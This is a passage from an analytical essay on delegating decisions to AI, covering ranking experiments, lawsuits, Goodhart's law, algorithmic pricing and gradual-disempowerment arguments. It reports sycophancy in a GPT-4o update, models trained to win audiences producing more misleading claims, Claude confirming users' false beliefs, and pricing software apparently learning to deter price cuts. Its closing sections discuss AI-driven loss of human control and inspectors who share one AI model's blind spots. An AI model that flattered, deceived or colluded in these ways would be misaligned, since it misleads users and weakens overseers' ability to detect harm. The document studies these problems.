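A ranker learns from users whose behaviour depends partly on what it has shown them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet et al., 2026) presents a simple model of this feedback loop. Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a highlight, which stands for a like or share, adds a further η. More popular articles move up the list, where more people click on them.

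Suppose 20 readers with extreme views click on an extreme article and six of them highlight it, while 80 moderate readers click on a moderate article and four highlight it. With η at zero, the moderate article ranks higher, with 80 points to 20. With η at 100, the highest value in the model, the extreme article ranks higher, with 620 points to 480. Moderate readers then see the extreme article near the top of the list, and some of them click on it.

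The model also includes personalisation, which reduces the credit that one political group's clicks give an article in another group's list. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured how people behave and then ran an experiment in which rankings changed as hundreds of participants clicked. Strong personalisation combined with a large reward for highlighting led people to read more extreme articles than a neutral ranking did, and widened the gap between what left and right read. The experiment tested both features together and measured only what people read, not whether their opinions changed. The evidence on opinions is much less clear.

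### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large randomised experiments on the company's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. Some users got a chronological feed, while others saw no reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources or no political advertisements. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

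This is strong evidence against the simple claim that ranking drives people apart. The experiments ran on the real platforms during a bitter campaign and measured general attitudes weeks or months later. Milli and colleagues instead asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet. Such short-term reactions are much easier to produce and may fade within the hour.

Critics reply that a few months is too short and that the participants had already spent years with a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second objection in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. The researchers paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks on a feed assigned at random. Some therefore switched ranking on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they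 had.

Switching ranking off changed no political attitude that the researchers measured. But among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, switching ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. A combined index of political views moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Partisanship, polarisation and well-being did not detectably change in either direction.

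The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. X's ranker showed more posts from conservative activists, and people who switched it on were more likely to start following them. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds held about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the ranker off does not undo those follows. If the same thing had happened on Facebook years earlier, ranking could have shifted people's opinions when it was new, and the 2020 experiments would still have found little change.

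That remains a hypothesis about Facebook. X is a more political platform, and the people on its chronological feed had chosen it, so they may also respond differently to ranking. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried better rankers instead of no ranker. Their browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 US adults on Facebook, Reddit and X over about six months, from before the 2024 presidential election until after it. Participants kept the normal feed or received one of five alternatives:

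- Two moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives defied the stereotypes about them.
- One added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals roughly two and a half years of growth. On the main index of polarisation, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

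| Outcome | Average effect of the alternative rankers |
|---|---|
| Polarisation index | Down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experience of social media | Worse by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | Down 0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence | No detectable effect |

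The worse experience came mainly from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Both put unfamiliar sources into people's feeds, and the researchers suggest that they may have displaced posts that users valued. The ranker that moved down insults and outrage reduced polarisation without detectably worsening users' experience.

Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance changed detectably. If there were no real effects and the outcomes were independent, three or more would pass the usual significance test by chance only about 1% of the time, but any one of the three could still be a fluke. The extension worked only on computers, while people mostly use social media on phones, so a platform that changed its own ranker might have a larger effect. The platform might also run into problems that a test on volunteers would miss.

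The main experiments are more consistent than their headlines suggest. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations on Gauthier and colleagues' combined measure of partisanship and polarisation, and an effect of 0.027 would fall within that margin. One study could therefore report no effect and another a small one even if ranking worked the same way in both.

### Why more data has not settled the argument

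Detecting effects this small takes a large sample. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers need fewer people if they measure each person before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, but they then depend on people staying for the last survey, which had 3,739 responses in that study.

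A small average effect may also hide large harms to a few people. If ranking moved 3% of users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations. On a platform with 100 million users, that 3% would be three million people. To find them, researchers would need to know which kinds of user to examine, or have samples far larger than most outsiders can afford. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for such differences between users.

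No experiment has had a society without ranked feeds to compare against. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users can see which posts spread and may write more like them, and those posts also reach people on chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues found hostility in 38% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 46% in the ranked one, but nobody knows what the figure would have been if Twitter had never ranked anything. The eight-point difference between the feeds would be the full effect of ranking if that figure were 38%, but if it were 25%, the full effect would be 21 points. The same problem arises when all ten insurers delegate at once.

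Users also partly sort themselves by politics. Efstratiou and colleagues found that people with similar politics had more accounts in common on their chronological feeds than on their ranked ones. Because a ranker learns from users' past behaviour, it is hard to say how much of a feed reflects the company's formula and how much reflects the user. Even the accounts in a chronological feed may be ones the user first found through the ranker years ago.

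The companies could answer some of these questions because they hold the data. A Twitter team once compared ranked and chronological feeds across about two million users, more than 2,000 times as many as Milli and colleagues could recruit. Outside researchers may have to accept a company's conditions to work with it, and without its help they often have to rely on browser extensions and users' reports. A company can also change its ranker during a study without telling anyone.

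### Is this a failure at all?

It is hard to say whether a ranked feed counts as over-delegation, because both the company and its users are delegating, and they may want different things. The company delegates an editor's work to a ranker, which works as intended if people stay longer and see more advertisements. Nothing in the experiments would make a company regret that.

Users of a ranked feed delegate the choice of what to read, though they may never have decided to. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% of people used the ranked feed, which was the default. There is a reasonable case that it serves them. Users rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall in 2023, they spend more time with them, and anyone who prefers the chronological feed can select it on X. Economists also tend to trust what people do over what they say in surveys, where respondents may describe the reader they would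 like to be.

People's behavior is ambiguous evidence of what they want when the ranker counts an angry reply as interest. Users' complaints about the ranker also concern political posts in particular, which affect people who never chose to see them.

A change in opinion is even harder to call a harm. Even if they accept every number in the study, someone who agrees with the conservative shift on X may see people learning facts that the traditional media had neglected, while someone who disagrees may see manipulation. A careful reviewer could in principle identify which refund refusals were wrongful, but could not identify a feed's mistakes without first deciding what a good feed is for.

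In experiments, the rankers on Twitter and later X chose political posts that were more hostile and that users liked less. Ranking can sometimes shift political views, but only one experiment, on one platform in one summer, shows this for a platform's own ranker. The experiments show little sign that changing adults' feeds affects their average well-being.

### What rivals, regulators and juries learned

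A social media company can see some of this evidence in its own data. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can make people more likely to keep using a platform. Many companies already do this to a small extent, but engagement still dominates because surveys produce far less data than clicks. People also spent more time on X under the alternative rankers, which suggests that a company's own ranker may not be the best one even for its business.

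Efstratiou and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservative voices, while their analysis and others found that right-leaning accounts gained reach from ranking. A regulator who believed that platforms were suppressing conservative voices would look for a different fault from one who believed that ranking was amplifying them.

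In March 2026, two US juries decided against Meta within a day of each other in cases about harm to children. State prosecutors brought the New Mexico case, and jurors there found that the company's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and set a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley testified that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and blamed it for making her mental health worse. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that jurors found negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, to be a substantial factor in harming her. They awarded her $3 million and recommended a further $3 million as punishment.

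The trial made some of the companies' internal knowledge public. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged internal documents showing that the company knew children under 13 were using its app. Testimony also suggested that Meta prioritized young users because they were more likely to stay for years. Kaley began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said her anxiety and depression began at 10. About ten years passed between the start of the harm she described and the first verdict on it.

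Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." Researchers face the same difficulty, but a jury only has to decide whether a product substantially contributed to one person's harm, and it hears weeks of evidence about her and the company. Small average effects among adults do not contradict the Los Angeles verdict, since neither Milli and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues studied children. The verdict cannot show how many other children the platforms have harmed.

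Neither case is finished. The Los Angeles judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal in July, and YouTube had joined by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico too.

The award in Kaley's case is small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 of them ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion. Some of the evidence may never become public. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants, but both settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to Business Standard's *Meta challenges US jury verdict in teen social media addiction case*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong those companies thought the claims against them were.

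Some governments have acted before the argument is settled. Australia has restricted children's use of social media, and in March the UK was testing a ban for under-16s. Like the trading pauses that followed the flash crash, an age limit can take effect before anyone agrees on the cause, but it doesn't address any harm to adults.

Companies also learn little about ranking itself from the lawsuits. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The companies objected repeatedly when questions came close to the content. Even if the verdict survives, a company could change how its app scrolls without changing the formula that chooses the posts.

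## Why selection on measured results can favour hidden failures

Like social media companies, firms that delegate refunds or insurance claims to AI measure only some of their effects. Competition rewards firms for their results, so how well it limits over-delegation depends on whose results the harm affects, and when.

### Growth and imitation

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can select among firms by their profits and losses alone, whether or not anybody understands the causes. *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, quotes his conclusion that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." Alchian compared firms to a plant whose leaves grow faster where they get more sun, although the plant has no plan to reach the light.

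To learn from another firm's loss, by contrast, a firm must know what caused it. The economist Sidney Winter made the same point about success in a criticism of Alchian, arguing that if a firm did well by accident, other firms cannot learn what it did right.

Managers can't learn from a silent failure, but it still slows the firm's growth. The wrongful refusals reduced the money the kitchen equipment company had to invest by about as much as the kettle order did. Slower growth therefore penalises hidden harm too, unless the harm falls on somebody else, arrives late or makes the firm's results look better.

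### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of any trait. In a market, the trait could be z, the share of its decisions that a firm delegates. Let w be the firm's growth over a year, so w is 1.02 for a firm that ends the year 2% larger. If every firm keeps the same z, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

The averages weight each firm by its size. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and delegation, which is positive if firms that delegate more tend to grow faster. The equation follows from arithmetic. After a year, each firm's market share is its old share multiplied by w and divided by average w. Averaging z with the new shares as weights and subtracting the old average gives Cov(w, z) divided by average w.

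Caution also brings no advantage when all ten insurers use the same faulty system. They all delegate to the same extent, so the covariance in the equation is zero however much harm the system does.

Suppose delegation saves a firm 3% of its revenue a year but does harm worth 5%, for a net loss to society of 2%. If a share *a* of the harm falls on the firm's own results, delegating changes those results by 3% − 5% × *a*, which is negative only if *a* is above 0.6. In the table, firms with half of the market delegate everything, the rest delegate nothing, and each firm grows by whatever it gains.

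| Share of the harm that the firm bears (a) | Effect on the firm's yearly results | Change in the delegating firms' market share after one year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the harm brings the firm money) | +4% | Up 0.98 points |
| 0 | +3% | Up 0.74 points |
| 0.2 | +2% | Up 0.50 points |
| 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 0.8 | −1% | Down 0.25 points |
| 1 | −2% | Down 0.51 points |

Differences in growth alone shift market share slowly. Even if firms bear all the harm, those that delegate fall behind by only 2% a year, so their market share takes about 109 years to fall from a half to a tenth. If customers reacted strongly enough that these firms fell behind by 10% a year, the same fall would still take 21 years.

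Imitation can change the market much faster than differences in growth, and it can spread a practice that loses money. Suppose a is 0.8, so delegation costs a firm a net 1% of revenue a year. Rivals know that the software saves 3%, because the supplier advertises it. They see little of the harm, because lost customers show up only as weak sales, which could have many causes. If one in ten of the firms that still use clerks copies the practice each year, five points of the market switch in the first year. Slower growth among the firms that delegate reduces their share by only about a quarter of a point. The full version of Price's equation has a second term for changes inside firms, and here that term is about 20 times as large as the covariance term.

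### Late harm and profitable harm

Suppose now that the firm bears all of the harm, but only after the six years it takes customers to discover that their policies don't cover what they expected. Insurers that delegate grow by 3% a year during that time and end up 19% larger than the rest. They then shrink by 2% a year, and it takes almost nine more years for them to return to the same size as the rest. An insurer that kept its clerks would have been right about the costs, but it could have closed or sold itself to a rival long before then.

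A failure that harms customers can also make money for the company. Each time the kitchen equipment company wrongly refuses a refund, it keeps the refund but loses $60 of future purchases. If the average refund is $80, it gains $20 each time, or $73,200 over the five years.

This reverses the effect of competition on the harm. If a is 0.2, the harm still costs the firm 1% of revenue, so a rival with an equally cheap but harmless system will grow faster. If a is below zero, that rival will grow more slowly. A private firm that profited from false shortfalls, as the Post Office did, might have outgrown a more honest rival.

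### Goodhart's law

Managers who can see only a proxy will usually try to improve the proxy. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. The business examples below are invented.

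In the **regressional** variant, the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a company tries 50 customer service systems for a week each and keeps the one with the best ratings. If quality and luck vary equally, the winner will score about 3.2 points above average, where one point is the standard deviation of quality. Only about 1.6 of those points reflect quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. It describes this variant as the easiest to overcome, since the company can discount the winner's score in advance.

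An extremal failure occurs when a proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions stops tracking it in unusual ones. Suppose a call centre finds that, among calls lasting five to twelve minutes, customers are happier after the shorter ones. It tunes a voice system to shorten calls, and the average falls to 90 seconds because the system ends many calls before solving the problem.

A causal failure can occur when the proxy moves with the goal but does not cause it. For example, loyal customers tend to install a shop's app. If the shop pays everyone $5 to install it, installations may triple while loyalty stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers also tend to be long, a model trained to score well may write longer answers that are no more informative.

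In the **adversarial** case, other parties may respond to the measure for their own reasons. A purchasing system favours suppliers that deliver on time, so some suppliers start marking parcels as delivered before they leave the van.

In each case the manager's figure improves, so the failure stays hidden unless somebody also checks the goal directly. The damage depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further achieves nothing, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extremely large gaps between proxy and goal occur.

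Suppose a company could build 1,000 versions of a sales system, and one of them sells far more than the rest by lying. If the company tries ten versions at random, it has a 1% chance of including that one. If it tries all 1,000, it will choose the lying version, because that version has the best sales figures. Competition that pushes firms to test more versions can therefore make a harmful choice more likely.

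### Rewarding the task that can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in 1991, in which a worker divides her time between a task her employer can measure and one it can't. For example, an employer can count the claims a clerk closes but can't measure how much she checks them for mistakes. A bonus for each closed claim rewards closing but not checking, so she checks less. If the work is worthless without some checking, and she would do a reasonable amount of both for a plain salary, the employer does best to pay no bonus. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a paper on how companies use AI to support decisions, cites their work and lists prudence, fairness and safety margins among the qualities that are hard to measure and to write into a contract.

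An employer can pay a salary instead of a bonus, but a firm in a competitive market can't avoid being paid by results. AI may also remove a protection that the salary gave. A clerk on a fixed salary may check claims out of professional pride, while a system trained only to close claims may not check them. An employer that replaces the clerk with such a system can lose the checking without having known about it.

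### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

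Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive figures and launched it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news digest, reports that users had complained that the model was obsequious. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

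OpenAI chose the worse model because it selected on measured results, and public complaints led it to correct the mistake within days. The correction depended on the change being abrupt, so that people could compare the model with the version they had used a week before. If OpenAI had spread the same change over ten updates, each would probably have passed the same tests, and users would have found the change much harder to notice.

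### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

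El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harm. The table shows results for the version that learned the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
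| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. In their summary, they report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misleading claims rose by only 5.7%. That gain is also the amount by which the share of contests won exceeded 50%, not an increase in the number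 of products sold.

In the sales results, training led Llama to make about 0.3 more misleading pitches per 100 and to win about six more contests per 100. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, these pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. This suggests that a company could have removed them and kept nearly all of its advantage, provided that GPT-4o had caught them all. Qwen made more misleading claims but won hardly any extra customers, so its audience was probably not rewarding the falsehoods.

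The sales gains carried over to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But neither the simulated customers nor the real participants received a product. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the original description didn't mention silicone. In a real shop, some buyers would have sent it back. The experiment had no returns, bad reviews or lawsuits, so *a* was zero by design, and the results show the effect of selection before customers discover a false claim.

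### Conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users from one week in December 2025. The classification ran through a tool that shows researchers summaries instead of users' messages. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to think a conspiracy was watching them.

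The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief, which most of these users still held. Ratings were well below average when users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote, and felt afterwards that the words weren't their own. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings once they recognise the harm.

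This does not show that the risky content caused the good ratings, because users choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't only reflect a preference for personal topics over technical ones. The share of rated conversations with such risks rose during the year, especially after May 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

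They also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and let the preference model choose. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often it picked a risky one. Anthropic had trained this model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect of raw user ratings. But it did not reliably choose the safer answers.

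### Petrol prices in Germany

Some German petrol stations have let software set their prices, and drivers appear to have paid more as a result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. The data exist because stations have had to report each price change to a public body since 2013. Pricing software that uses AI became widely available in 2017.

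No record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Well-run stations might both adopt the software and earn more for other reasons, so a simple comparison could mislead. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which should not depend on how well any one station is managed.

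Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted but rose by about 38% if both did. Prices there rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, when one station cut its price, its rival was more likely to respond with an immediate cut, so a cut won few customers. The researchers think the software had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. They knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively.

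Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a revised analysis in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The revised analysis classes about 20% of stations as adopters and puts the average rise in margins at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted. The average effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions find a large effect where every competitor delegated.

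The station owners had no reason to regret delegating, so this is not over-delegation. The drivers' loss appeared in the stations' accounts as profit. A driver who compared prices on her phone would have found both local stations expensive. Economists could trace the price increase because they had a full record of prices and could compare places where none, some or all of the stations had adopted the software. Even so, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) appeared in its final journal version seven years after the software became widely available. The public record may also have contributed to the increase, since Clark and Ershov point out that it provides pricing software with training data and perfect information on rivals' prices.

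### When firms and buyers can correct the problem

Besides short-term figures, companies track whether customers come back, which should reveal harms that customers feel. This works best when the effect is large and the company has kept a comparison group.

Suppose the kitchen equipment company sends a random tenth of its refund requests to clerks. About 60% of customers normally buy again within a year, but those wrongly refused a refund are 30 percentage points less likely to do so. In the first year, the share who buy again would be only about 0.4 points lower among the system's customers than among the clerks', well within the chance variation of about 1.5 points. In the fifth year the gap would be about 3.3 points, and the company might notice. Rechecking a sample of decisions would have exposed the fault much sooner.

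Buyers can also switch if they notice the harm and have an alternative. ChatGPT's users recognised the flattery within days. German drivers could see the price but often had no cheaper station nearby. People whose false beliefs Claude confirmed mostly didn't know anything was wrong, and some might have preferred an assistant that agreed with them.

Better measures can fix the problem once somebody knows what to measure. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over a behaviour problem even when the A/B tests looked good. A new test can become a target, so it helps to keep it out of training. Competition regulators could run pricing software against simulated rivals before stations use it, as Clark and Ershov suggest, and flag any program that punishes price cuts.

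Whether a firm will pay for such a measure voluntarily depends on how much of the harm it bears. When a is 0.2, the harm costs the firm 1% of its revenue, so finding and fixing it is worthwhile if doing so costs less. When a is −0.2, fixing the harm costs the firm 1% of its revenue plus the cost of the repair, and a rival that leaves its system alone will grow faster. A rule that made all ten insurers measure and correct the same harm would remove that advantage, but regulators can write such a rule only after somebody has identified the harm.

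## Would a society-wide drift from human interests be noticed?

Outsiders such as judges, journalists, hospital researchers and another company's security team exposed most of the failures described so far. Some researchers expect the largest failure of delegation to leave no outsiders to expose it. In their forecast, economies, governments and cultures hand decisions to AI a few at a time, each for a sensible reason, and the results drift away from what people want without a breakdown to warn them. No society has delegated enough to test this forecast, but there is evidence on some of the steps that determine whether anyone would notice.

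### Measurable goals

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential version of the argument in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues quote his prediction that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A shop can test a thousand advertisements in a week and keep the one that sells most. A school system can't test a thousand curricula and keep the one that gives pupils the best lives, because the results take decades and people disagree about what to count. Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

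1. Trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure quickly than for goals they can't.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens this gap.
3. Companies and states that pursue measurable goals harder outgrow those that hold back.
4. Under enough pressure, the measures stop tracking what people want.
5. People can repair the measures for a while, but the repairs eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.
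6. Therefore measurable goals, and not people's intentions, come to set society's course, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The claim that measures fail under pressure is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. The claim that repairs will stop working is much more open to doubt. OpenAI repaired its launch tests within weeks of the flattery problem, and Christiano gives no date or threshold after which people could no longer make such repairs.

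### Systems that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from a different question, which is why large social systems serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people in order to run. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. The researchers think people overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. Their argument has five steps:

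1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI can replace much of that work and cooperation, and competition rewards whoever replaces it.
3. Systems that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less leverage over them.
4. Each system influences the others, so companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion.
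5. Therefore people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

As partial evidence, they point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Norway fits this comparison poorly. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily.

In the milder version of this future, people may not feel that anything is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy grows by 10% a year while workers' share of income falls by two percentage points a year from 60%. Workers' total income more than doubles over almost 20 years, even as their share drops to about 20%. It then falls to zero over the next ten years. Economists who track the share could see the decline within a few years, but workers who look at their pay would see it rise for almost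 two decades.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes one abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms weaken society until some triggering event brings it down. She reasons that:

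1. AI causes many harms that a society can survive one at a time, such as fraud, false information and job losses.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so damage in one spreads to the rest.
3. Each harm leaves society less able to absorb the next.
4. Past some threshold, even a modest shock sets off failures that reinforce one another.
5. Therefore an existential catastrophe doesn't require a single all-powerful AI.

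Many of these harms would be obvious. In Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals also break into household devices, and people at first treat each theft as an isolated case. But people could fail to notice how little more their society can take. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find the threshold beyond which a society can't recover. Without it, people in a country that has recovered from ten shocks can't tell whether it would recover from an eleventh.

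### Preferences that change along with society

To notice a drift, people need to compare the present with something else. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI's influence over culture, argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses but not cultural ones, because culture forms the preferences they would judge by. If AI slowly changes what people value, they experience the change as wanting different things. The manager who compared each week's complaints with the previous four weeks had a similar problem, but here the baseline that moves is people's own values.

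People can notice a society-wide change in what they care about. Pollsters can ask the same question for 50 years, and old letters and films show what earlier generations cared about. An experiment on X's feed detected a shift in political opinion after about seven weeks because it had a comparison group.

Records can't show whether a change is bad, however. Most people in rich countries reject their great-grandparents' views on the role of women, and few consider this a loss, though their great-grandparents might have. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, but argue that one can still compare how cultures affect people's welfare. Such comparisons would help reveal a rise in loneliness or illness, but would be less useful if people simply came to care less about making their own decisions.

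People who are losing influence can also feel that they are gaining it. An official who once spent a month on a policy paper can now type two sentences to an AI and get a better paper within hours. She gets more done, but less and less of it reflects her own judgment.

### Inspectors who use the same software

Even if people keep a fixed standard, somebody still has to check the present against it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Sensing can fail because information is distorted, or because measures are too coarse or lag behind events, as pay lags behind workers' share of income in the example above.

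Delegation can distort the information that inspectors receive. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI decisions in government to become too complex for people to review without using more AI, so oversight boards might keep meeting but have little control. Suppose two inspectors each miss 20% of a lender's harmful decisions. If their errors are unrelated, 4% get past both, but if they rely on the same AI model and miss the same cases, 20% do, and a third inspector using that model doesn't help.

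AI can also improve supervision, as when it helped Hugging Face catch its intruders. An inspector can reduce shared errors by using a different model from the one used by the company it inspects, and by having people recheck a random sample. The rechecking only works while the inspector employs people who can do the job without AI.

### Doctors who got used to AI help

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions lose some of their judgment each time they bypass people, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the machines. The paper contains no measurements, but there is one from medicine.

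In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards.

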